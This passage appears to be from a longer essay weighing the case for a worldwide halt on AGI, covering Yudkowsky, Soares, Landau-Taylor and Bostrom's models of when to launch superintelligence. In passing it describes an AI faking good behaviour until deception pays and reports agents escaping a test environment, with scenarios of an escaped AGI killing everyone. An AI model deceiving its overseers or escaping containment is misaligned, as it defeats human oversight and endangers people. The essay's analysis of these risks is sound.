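In the same autumn, MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) directed supporters to Yudkowsky's *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but students with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time.

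Each student looks calm while checking how the others are reacting, so each sees only calm people. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. But an alarm lets people leave without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it.

Yudkowsky predicted that there would never be a clear alarm for AGI, because people could dispute every sign of its approach. People can misjudge even their own inventions. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. At one conference, most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky then asked the panel to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One answer was scoring 80 or 90% on a test of common-sense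 language understanding, where the best result was then between 50 and 60%. Within months another team reached about 70%.

He was also sceptical that a shock would help. His "law of continued failure" holds that an institution incompetent enough to make an obvious mistake is usually too incompetent to correct it after a disaster. For example, he wouldn't expect a country that protects each citizen's bank accounts with a single nine-digit number to change the system after thieves steal a hundred million of the numbers.

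The events of 2026 fit only part of this. Yudkowsky had expected the prestigious heads of AI groups to keep ridiculing the fear of extinction even when AGI was almost complete. Instead, the heads of the leading companies asked for slower progress that September, so if AGI is close, he was wrong about them. But the break-in at Hugging Face didn't produce agreement on what to do, and intelligent people who considered it could still conclude, as Decker did, that AI had no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years.

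### Bridges and reactors

In "AGI Ruin," Yudkowsky complains that people trying to build AGI take less care than ordinary engineers take to keep a bridge standing. He writes that they worry about who will own AGI and its rewards, not about what it would take to make it safe.

In the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares make a harsher comparison, between AI engineers and the operators at Chernobyl. The operators neglected their safety manuals, but they had them, and people understood the physics of the reactor. AI engineers have no such manual because nobody understands the inside of an AI well enough to write one. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the field is "not even close to the Chernobyl level of competence".

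The engineers are careless in one comparison and lack knowledge in the other. A careless bridge-builder could start checking the steel tomorrow, but an engineer with no theory of steel can't know whether the bridge will hold, however careful she is. Yudkowsky and Soares think the knowledge is missing, which is a problem even for careful companies. Better managers and stricter regulators might be enough if carelessness were the only problem.

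### Is the problem itself too hard?

In 2024, MIRI gave a mainly technical explanation for its pessimism. It said the "primary reason" was that humanity understands far less about aligning smarter-than-human systems than the task probably requires.

Yudkowsky illustrates the gap with an example from the history of AI. A neural network learns by sending an error signal backwards through its layers. For decades, most networks used the sigmoid function, which multiplies the signal by at most a quarter at each layer, leaving aside the strength of the connections. After ten layers, less than a millionth of the signal remains (0.25¹⁰). ReLU, which replaced the sigmoid in many networks, outputs its input or zero, whichever is larger, and passes the signal through its active units at full strength. ReLU is simpler than the sigmoid and works better, but the field took decades to find and adopt it.

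He meant this example to show that alignment may have simple solutions that nobody has found yet. The example is also evidence against blaming everything on institutions. The researchers who used sigmoids had every reason to want something better and lost only time when a network failed, but they still needed decades to find it.

"AGI Ruin" already contains the book's argument that developers' methods must work the first time developers use them on an AI able to kill everyone, and Yudkowsky traces nearly all of the danger to this. He also guesses how many problems will stay hidden until late, using deception as his example. An AI has little reason to fake good behaviour until it could gain by it, and if deception is about average in how early it appears, roughly half of the problems will appear even later.

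Yudkowsky would accept an AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, as long as it did something powerful enough to prevent later disasters. He thinks almost all of the difficulty is in getting from near-certain extinction to some real chance of survivors.

These arguments concern the problem and would apply to any civilisation. A simple formula separates them from the arguments about institutions:

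risk = (chance that someone builds a superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it safe) × (chance that such a superintelligence kills everyone)

If both chances are 90%, the risk is 81%. A civilisation that was good at waiting might cut the first chance to 5%, which would lower the risk to 4.5%. If the alignment problem were easier and the second chance fell to 5% instead, the risk would also be 4.5%. So you can't tell from a high total whether the person who gives it is pessimistic about people or about the problem.

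The case for a halt rests mostly on the chance that a superintelligence built with present methods would be harmful. If it would probably be harmless, even a badly run world could go ahead. Distrust of institutions explains why advocates of a halt expect someone to build it anyway.

The advocates say that even a much more competent civilisation would halt. In the fiction Yudkowsky described in 2021, the well-coordinated world shut down progress in its computing industry. In "AGI Ruin" he imagines a world that survives. It would have started earlier, and half of the physicists who went into string theory would have worked on alignment instead. People who proposed plans would look for the flaws themselves instead of leaving that to critics. Anyone who warned of a danger to the whole planet would get either a plan or a reason why it couldn't happen.

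Yudkowsky then adds that "a lot of those better worlds will die anyway". Competent people can remove the deadline, but they still get only one attempt. He thinks humanity would be in danger if it had unlimited retries but too little time, or unlimited time but only one try. It is therefore too strong to claim that halt advocates doubt only the people in charge. They think competent people would treat superintelligence as exceptionally dangerous to build, and would wait.

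### The same governments would have to enforce the halt

Ben Landau-Taylor, an analyst who studies industrial economics, uses distrust of institutions to argue against the halt itself. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025), he argues that people who want to delay AI assume society will use the extra time well. He thinks American government has been getting worse for decades, and that Eisenhower's administration would have handled a world-changing technology better than Obama's, and Obama's better than Biden's. If that continues, a ten-year delay would leave the decision to less capable people.

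He also expects lobbying to backfire. He writes that when the US government becomes convinced a technology is powerful, it develops it for military use. Campaigners who persuade the government that AI will decide humanity's future may get a military AI project, staffed by the same researchers. He thinks they made this mistake before, when their warnings inspired entrepreneurs to found AI companies. In 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, one of them then head of MIRI, whether raising awareness might speed up AI. He says both thought it quite possible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh that risk.

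He also doesn't think the campaigners could govern AI better themselves. Yudkowsky's followers set up the Center for Applied Rationality hoping to train people to reason much more reliably. Landau-Taylor says that the training didn't work and that the movement had given up on this goal by about 2017.

Landau-Taylor respects the logic of Yudkowsky's plan to wait for smarter humans more than that of any other proposal to slow AI down. He calls its premises absurd, but thinks the plan would at least help if they were all true. He estimates it would take 50 years with extraordinary luck (25 to develop the enhancement and 25 for the children to grow up), and more probably a century or several. He considers a worldwide ban of that length almost impossible. He also expects governments to gain more surveillance powers each time they lower the limit on computing power.

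Landau-Taylor's argument about timing has aged badly. He saw no reason to think AGI was coming soon, and argued that when neither its date nor the length of a delay was known, the delay could as easily make things worse as better. Less than two years later, Amodei reported that AI was helping to build its successors. Landau-Taylor's remedy is to have officials who understand the fields they regulate, universities free of fraud, and technology companies run by engineers. These reforms would be slow, so a delay would help anyone attempting them.

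Yudkowsky's view of what governments do with power is better supported. In his TIME essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he had already written that the moratorium should allow no exceptions for governments or militaries. Enforcing that rule would be harder than writing it into a treaty, because the generals of every country that signed would still have a reason to want an exception, and the institutions he distrusts would have to refuse them.

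How much a decline in government matters also depends on what the time is for. The decline defeats the plan if the time is for improving government, but it does less harm if the time is for research, because a proof published in 2030 will still be valid in 2040 whoever is president. A commenter on an EA Forum repost of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* suggested a third use. The commenter thought plans like Yudkowsky's were "laughably unlikely" but expected AI to cause smaller disasters first, and said slower development would give people more time to learn from them. Yudkowsky can't rely much on that argument, since he doubts both that institutions learn from disasters and that lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones.

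### Is forbidding easier than aligning?

Advocates can answer that enforcing a ban is much easier for governments than solving alignment is for engineers. Officials already know how to count chips, inspect buildings and fine companies, and a ban requires no scientific discovery. A ban also allows some mistakes. Inspectors who miss a hidden data centre can still shut it down later, provided they find it before anyone there builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares write that stopping "might not even be all that hard", and that the main obstacle is leaders who haven't recognised the danger.

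This is a good reply, but a ban has to keep working. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 55% chance of lasting thirty years (0.98³⁰) and a 13% chance of lasting a century. The reply is therefore much stronger for a halt of a decade or two than for one of several generations.

Ending the halt would also take judgement from regulators. In a 2024 footnote, MIRI says one attraction of enhancing people or emulating human brains instead is that the risks are far lower and officials can more easily see whether the project has worked, so the plan is better suited to mediocre regulators.

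In the discussion under Soares's *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022), people cited two cases as proof that governments can act sensibly on a threat. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons under the Nunn–Lugar programme. Governments and companies also repaired the Y2K date fault before 2000.

Yudkowsky, quoted in the same discussion, thought nuclear weapons were easier to control because many countries have no uranium to mine, centrifuges remained hard to build, and the great powers all wanted to keep the weapons from spreading. Bombs also "did not produce streams of gold" that grew as their owner got closer to an explosion at some unknown point. AI does make money, and it makes more as it improves. He accepted that AI chips might be controllable because their supply chain is narrow, and MIRI's draft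 treaty depends on that. The precedents show that rival governments can cooperate over a danger they all recognise, but none required them to give up so much money for so long.

MIRI also took hope from the fact that the public and politicians reacted more sensibly in 2023 than it had expected. People in authority did begin to say more sensible things, which should lower anyone's confidence in the law of continued failure. But a senator risks nothing by asking people for their p(doom), as Schumer did, and by early December 2026 Congress had still passed no law to slow AI down.

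### A practice run with viruses

Soares had proposed a harder test, a worldwide ban on gain-of-function research, which Yudkowsky also recommended. In early 2021 Soares advised people who worried about AI to first try to make governments sensible about biological risks, as practice. A pandemic had just killed millions of people, and he estimated that the push for the research came from about half a dozen researchers who found it interesting. AI had enormous economic interests behind it, and its danger was more abstract. By October 2022 he judged that the effort had achieved "approximately nothing".

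Several readers thought he was giving up too early. One had worked on policy in Britain during the pandemic and found it surprisingly easy to have influence. Another pointed out that campaigners normally expect a major law to take six to ten years. A third noted that a government can be competent at one job and hopeless at an easier one.

They were partly right. In *Caring, the problem within*, Simon Wain-Hobson wrote that after thirteen years of argument, action against dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States had finally come from "a most unexpected quarter", an executive order from President Trump. European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia hadn't followed. Soares had asked for a worldwide ban, so governments still haven't passed his test, but "approximately nothing" is no longer a fair description of what they've done. For AI, the thirteen-year delay is more worrying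 than the other countries' failure to act, because many people who want a halt think a superintelligence could arrive in much less time.

The target of Soares's pessimism has also changed. In 2022, a commenter explaining his position said Soares thought the best companies were much closer than the best governments to being able to handle AGI. Soares now asks governments to stop the companies. A lower opinion of the companies and a slightly higher one of governments could explain that change, but a general belief that institutions are hopeless couldn't.

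### Vaccines, genes and reactors

Yudkowsky and Soares mostly want looser rules in fields other than AI, which they probably wouldn't if they had turned against technology in general. Yudkowsky complained that a regulator kept Omegaven, a better treatment, from babies. Soares wanted governments to remove "needless bureaucracy around vaccines" and build more capacity to make them. Both support embryo selection and gene editing to produce smarter people, which goes further than most governments would allow. In his TIME essay, the only exception to a halt that Yudkowsky would consider was for medical research.

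Yudkowsky and Soares's remarks on nuclear power are weaker evidence. Landau-Taylor compares people who try to slow AI to the activists who opposed reactors, but Yudkowsky and Soares use reactors as an example of a machine that is better understood than AI. They would probably not choose that example if they thought nobody could run a reactor safely. But the comparison is a judgement of AI engineers, and Yudkowsky and Soares could make it whatever they thought about building more power stations.

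They like most biology but not gain-of-function research, and that exception shows where they draw the line. A bad batch of vaccine harms the people who receive it, and doctors everywhere can learn from the mistake. An engineered virus can spread to people who never agreed to the experiment, and a superintelligence might leave nobody alive to learn from it. Joy drew a similar line in 2000, around things that copy themselves. Better-run laboratories would make such work safer, but someone who reasons this way would still want a very good reason to do it at all.

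## The cost of waiting weighed against the risk of extinction

Yudkowsky once thought he had a very good reason to build a superintelligence quickly. By his count in 2000, 150,000 people died every day, and a good superintelligence might save everyone still alive when it arrived. If he was right, more than 50 million people lose their chance of being saved during each year of a halt.

Yudkowsky was willing to take a large risk for this. In a September 1998 mailing-list message, he said he expected some generation to have to choose between the Singularity and extinction sooner or later, and asked, "Why push it off, even if we could?" Another subscriber objected that people couldn't rely on surviving. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody could assume a 90% chance of survival, but thought people could act as if they had one, because powerful forces were already destabilising the world.

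Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* reproduces an exchange in which a puzzled outsider asked the Singularity Institute why it would hasten an event that was more likely than not to be a disaster. The institute replied that it wanted to make Friendly AI more likely. The questioner thought nobody could tell whether hurrying or postponing gave better odds, but a philosopher had already published a way to compare them.

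### Ten trillion lives a second

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, later wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that introduced many academics to the dangers of AI. In "Astronomical Waste", Bostrom (2003) began with the case for hurrying. He imagined a civilisation that had settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, and estimated how many lives each moment of delay would prevent:

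1. The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second.
3. Simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second, so each star could support 10²⁵ simulated people at once, and the supercluster 10³⁸.
4. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay prevents 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so each second of delay prevents roughly 10²⁹.

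Readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person can count only biological humans, assuming ten billion per star. Each second of delay then prevents more than ten trillion lives.

Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction does more good than speeding up technology, because extinction would lose all future lives and not just the share lost to a delay. If the stars stay usable for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1% of that time. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds at least as much to the expected number of lives. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom valued each percentage point of reduced risk at more than 10 million years of delay.

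He advised anyone who gives future lives full weight to minimise existential risk, the risk that something destroys intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limits what it can become.

He reached a less definite answer for people who care only about those who are alive now or will exist anyway. On that view, sudden extinction in 2003 would have cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a disaster of roughly the same order as world poverty or disease. But he thought there was at least a 1% chance that some of those alive could survive long enough to share in the settled galaxies, though only if the technology arrived before they died. Anyone who held this view therefore had to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger that people would die of old age first.

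### When to wait another year

Suppose someone could launch a superintelligence today or a year from now. Waiting is better if

(fall in the chance of AI catastrophe) × (what is at stake) > (benefits lost in the year) + (chance of extinction from other causes in the year) × (what is at stake)

Dividing everything by what is at stake turns this into a comparison of percentages. The two examples below assume that safety research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, and that other extinction risks, such as engineered diseases, add up to 0.1% a year. Both figures are invented.

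If all future people count, a year's delay loses about a billionth of the future, so the yearly cut in AI risk needed to justify waiting is almost exactly the 0.1% risk from other causes. Torres reports that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10. At that level, a year of research cuts the risk by one percentage point, ten times the threshold. Waiting remains the better choice until the AI risk has fallen to 1%, which takes about 22 years. It takes about 43 years if the risk starts at 95%, just below the figure Torres gives for Yudkowsky.

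Both waits are far shorter than 10 million years, which is the delay that would offset the benefit of cutting extinction risk by one percentage point, not a recommended wait. Even if there were no other extinction risks, the best wait with a starting risk of 10% would be about 150 years, because by then research would have removed nearly all the risk it could.

If only people now alive count, waiting a year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction from AI by more than the share of people who die that year. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of a world population of about 8.3 billion. Other extinction risks raise the threshold to 0.85%. If the AI risk is 10%, a year of research lowers it by slightly more than that, so waiting is better, but only for about a year and a half.

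| Chance of AI catastrophe today | Best wait, counting all future people | Best wait, counting only people now alive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 years | 1½ years |
| 95% | 43 years | 23 years |

Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky should want a halt lasting decades, whichever view they take of whose lives count. The choice of view matters most to the conclusion for someone who thinks the risk of extinction is about 10%.

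The rule slightly overstates the harm of waiting, because a person who dies during the year loses only a chance of being saved, and that chance is small if a launch would probably kill everyone. Correcting for this lengthens each wait in the table by less than a year.

The results depend heavily on the size of the other dangers. If those came to 0.3% a year, someone who counted all future people would launch at an AI risk of about 3%. Binder weighed the same two kinds of risk in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) and was surprised how easily accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity. Binder also warned that selfish people who cared about their own survival should be willing to accept a higher risk.

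### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In February 2026 the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2026) drew attention to Bostrom's new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), in a post of the same name. The paper returned to the interests of people now alive. Bostrom reversed the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by writing that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence. He rejected the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, preferring to compare it to heart surgery that might kill a patient who will soon die without it.

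His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying is about 0.07% a year, they would have about 1,400 years left. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

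Bostrom then allowed the launch to wait for safety research. In this model, ordinary causes kill people at a yearly rate *m*₀, which a successful launch lowers to *m*₁. The chance of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a rate *r*. The launch date that gives people the longest average life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

and if the result is negative, the best date is today. He set *m*₀ at 1/40 and *m*₁ at 1/1,400. These are some of the waits he found:

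| Share of remaining risk removed each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk | 99% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years | 36 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

The longest waits are justified when the starting risk of extinction is high and safety research reduces it slowly, but still fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. Faster research would reduce the risk sooner and shorten the wait, while very slow research would not justify a delay.

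Bostrom's death rate overstates the harm of waiting. Spreading deaths evenly over 40 years of remaining life means that 2.5% of people die each year, but the actual share is about 0.75%, because most people alive today are not yet old. Using 0.75% in the formula lengthens the eight-month wait in the table to about eleven years. That is a little too long, since today's population will die faster as it ages, but the correct figure is closer to a decade than to eight months.

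Other assumptions matter as much. If the risk starts at 50% and research reduces it by 1% a year, caring 3% less about each later year changes the best wait from zero to 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best wait is zero again. Some of the waits in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* exceed 800 years, and one reader complained that it was hard to learn anything from a range of zero to a thousand years.

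Bostrom also allowed for people who wouldn't risk the life they have for an even chance of doubling it. For them, if the starting risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is a little over eight years, after which a launch still has about a 21% chance of killing everyone.

The paper's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", comes from a model in which safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. In one scenario, AGI arrives in five years, and research then removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the following year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. The best pause before launching is about nine months if today's risk is 20%, sixteen months if it is 50%, and five years if it is 95%. When Bostrom also let the decision-maker choose how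 soon AGI arrived, the best plan was often to reach AGI faster and pause at that point. Alexander wants a leading company to use its head start at about the same stage.

Bostrom wrote that his analysis didn't by itself support any particular policy. But Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as mostly favouring rushing, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so he is one of the existing people whose lives Bostrom wants to lengthen, and he fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

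### Would the extra time make AI safer?

Every argument for delay assumes that the danger shrinks while people wait. If it doesn't, the only options in Bostrom's simplest model are to launch now or never. Whether the danger shrinks depends partly on whether governments would use the time well and whether researchers can learn enough from the systems they have.

Bostrom thinks researchers will learn most from a finished AGI, which is a good reason to stop late. But in his model the catastrophe can happen only at launch, so keeping an AGI in the laboratory adds no danger. In the scenario above, the first sixteen months of study cut a 20% risk to about 10.5%. If the AGI had an 11% chance of escaping and killing everyone during those months, the pause would gain nothing. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in 2026 without anyone launching them, so this omission matters in practice.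 Yudkowsky and Soares would put the chance of such an escape much higher, which is why they want to stop before AGI is built.

Diminishing returns are a stronger argument against a long halt. Researchers solve the easier problems first, and Bostrom assumes that after the first sixteen months, five more years of work would remove less than a quarter of the remaining risk. At that rate, people now alive would soon lose more from waiting than they gained.

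Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that their plan doesn't depend on steady progress. They want smarter people to work on the problem, who might achieve little for thirty years and then a great deal at once. A rule based only on the coming year gives the wrong answer in this case. Suppose a third of the people now alive died during the thirty years, and the risk then fell from 90% to 10%. Someone alive today would have a 60% chance of reaching the good future (two thirds of 90%), against 10% from launching now. So the plan could make sense even for someone who cared only about people now alive. If today's risk were only 10%, waiting thirty years would lower that person's chance from 90% to 67% at best.

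With better medicine, fewer people would die during any delay. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is already available and today's risk is 95%. If the death rate then fell to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would grow from about six years to 25. He thinks longevity research has been slow so far, but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader thought he should have put a probability on such a breakthrough in his main analysis. Another pointed out that his reasoning also applies to cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later and doesn't put anyone else at risk. Bostrom replied that hardly anybody signs up for it.

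Halt advocates have proposed exceptions for medical AI, which give them a practical answer to concerns about the people who die each day during a halt. If the exceptions worked, a halt could continue with fewer of these deaths, its main drawback. But an AI able to cure ageing might need many of the abilities a halt is meant to prevent.

### A halt that never ends

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could do harm. One applies directly to a halt with no end date, which might become what Bostrom calls a "permaban" without anyone deciding to make it permanent.

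He compares this to a swimmer who has resolved to go in but stops at the edge of the cold water, where waiting another minute always seems worth it. Officials could keep postponing a launch in the same way. The delays could also continue without any weakness of will, if the people in charge are never very old or very ill. They would each have good personal reasons to wait a few decades, and by then other people with the same reasons would have replaced them.

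Competition normally prevents endless delay, because a leading company's pause to take precautions ends as soon as a rival catches up. A worldwide ban with good inspectors removes the rivals, so the better MIRI's halt worked, the less pressure there would be to end it. Bostrom thinks the danger of endless delay is greater if the ban comes from a mass movement that makes the idea of superintelligence shameful than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. He sees more promise in smaller agreements, such as one in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

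By his 2003 definition, a permanent ban could itself be an existential catastrophe, since it might drastically limit what humanity can become. Suppose a halt would lower the risk from AI from 50% to 10%, and that a halt that never ends is no better than extinction. The halt is still worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent is below 44%. At that limit, a 56% chance that the halt ends, multiplied by a 90% chance of surviving AI afterward, is about equal to the 50% chance of surviving without a halt. If the halt would lower the risk from 10% to 1%, the limit is only 9%. The possibility of a permanent ban is therefore a much stronger argument against a halt for people who think the risk is moderate than for people who expect AI to kill everyone.

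MIRI's treaty drafters suggest conditions for ending the halt, but advocates have a better reply, which is that people can reverse an unnecessary halt but not extinction. A parliament that inherits an unnecessary ban in 2080 can repeal it, so even a halt that lasts far too long is not as bad as extinction. Repeal would still come too late for people who died before it.

### Whose lives, and whose decision?

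On LessWrong, many of the objections to Bostrom's paper concerned his choice to count only existing people, and only the length and quality of their lives. One reader answered that existing people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that his paper did consider love for children, which favours waiting, but that people also love their parents, which favours hurrying. He added that he wouldn't endorse the view he had analysed as the whole of ethics, but thought it might be one part of a more complicated view and so worth working out separately.

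Another critic called it indefensible as a basis for public decisions, and pointed to governments that plan to contain nuclear waste for centuries. Bostrom answered that governments spend much more on people alive today and often leave debt to their successors. Both are right about what governments do, but neither example shows what voters would choose if they knew extinction was one of the options. Voters might give less weight to people in the distant future and still care a great deal whether any exist.

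Some readers thought he had left out the worst outcomes, such as powerful people aligning a superintelligence to themselves and holding everyone else in inescapable servitude. One participant replied that machines better than humans at everything would remove the economic reason for servitude. Another replied that people also dominate others because they enjoy it. The chance of outcomes worse than death lowers the risk that people should accept in launching a superintelligence. But it supports a halt only if the halt would make those outcomes less likely. A safer way of controlling AI wouldn't make them less likely if the wrong people controlled it.

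Another problem with the surgery comparison is that a surgeon normally asks for the patient's consent. Bostrom accepts that the best date differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old can wait thirty years for better odds, but an 85-year-old with heart disease can't, and poor people have less to lose from an early launch than people who live comfortably. He thinks giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore bring the date forward. But whichever date a government or company chose, it would be imposing it on billions of people who wanted a different one, including many who don't want to live for 1,400 years.

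Average life expectancy can also rise when most people die. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the "risk" in his models to mean the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each would pass his simplest test, because it raises the average from 40 years to 56. He offers that test only as a measure of life expectancy and considers caution and fairness separately. A government that used it to set a launch date would, in this case, accept the deaths of most of its citizens so that the rest could live very long lives.
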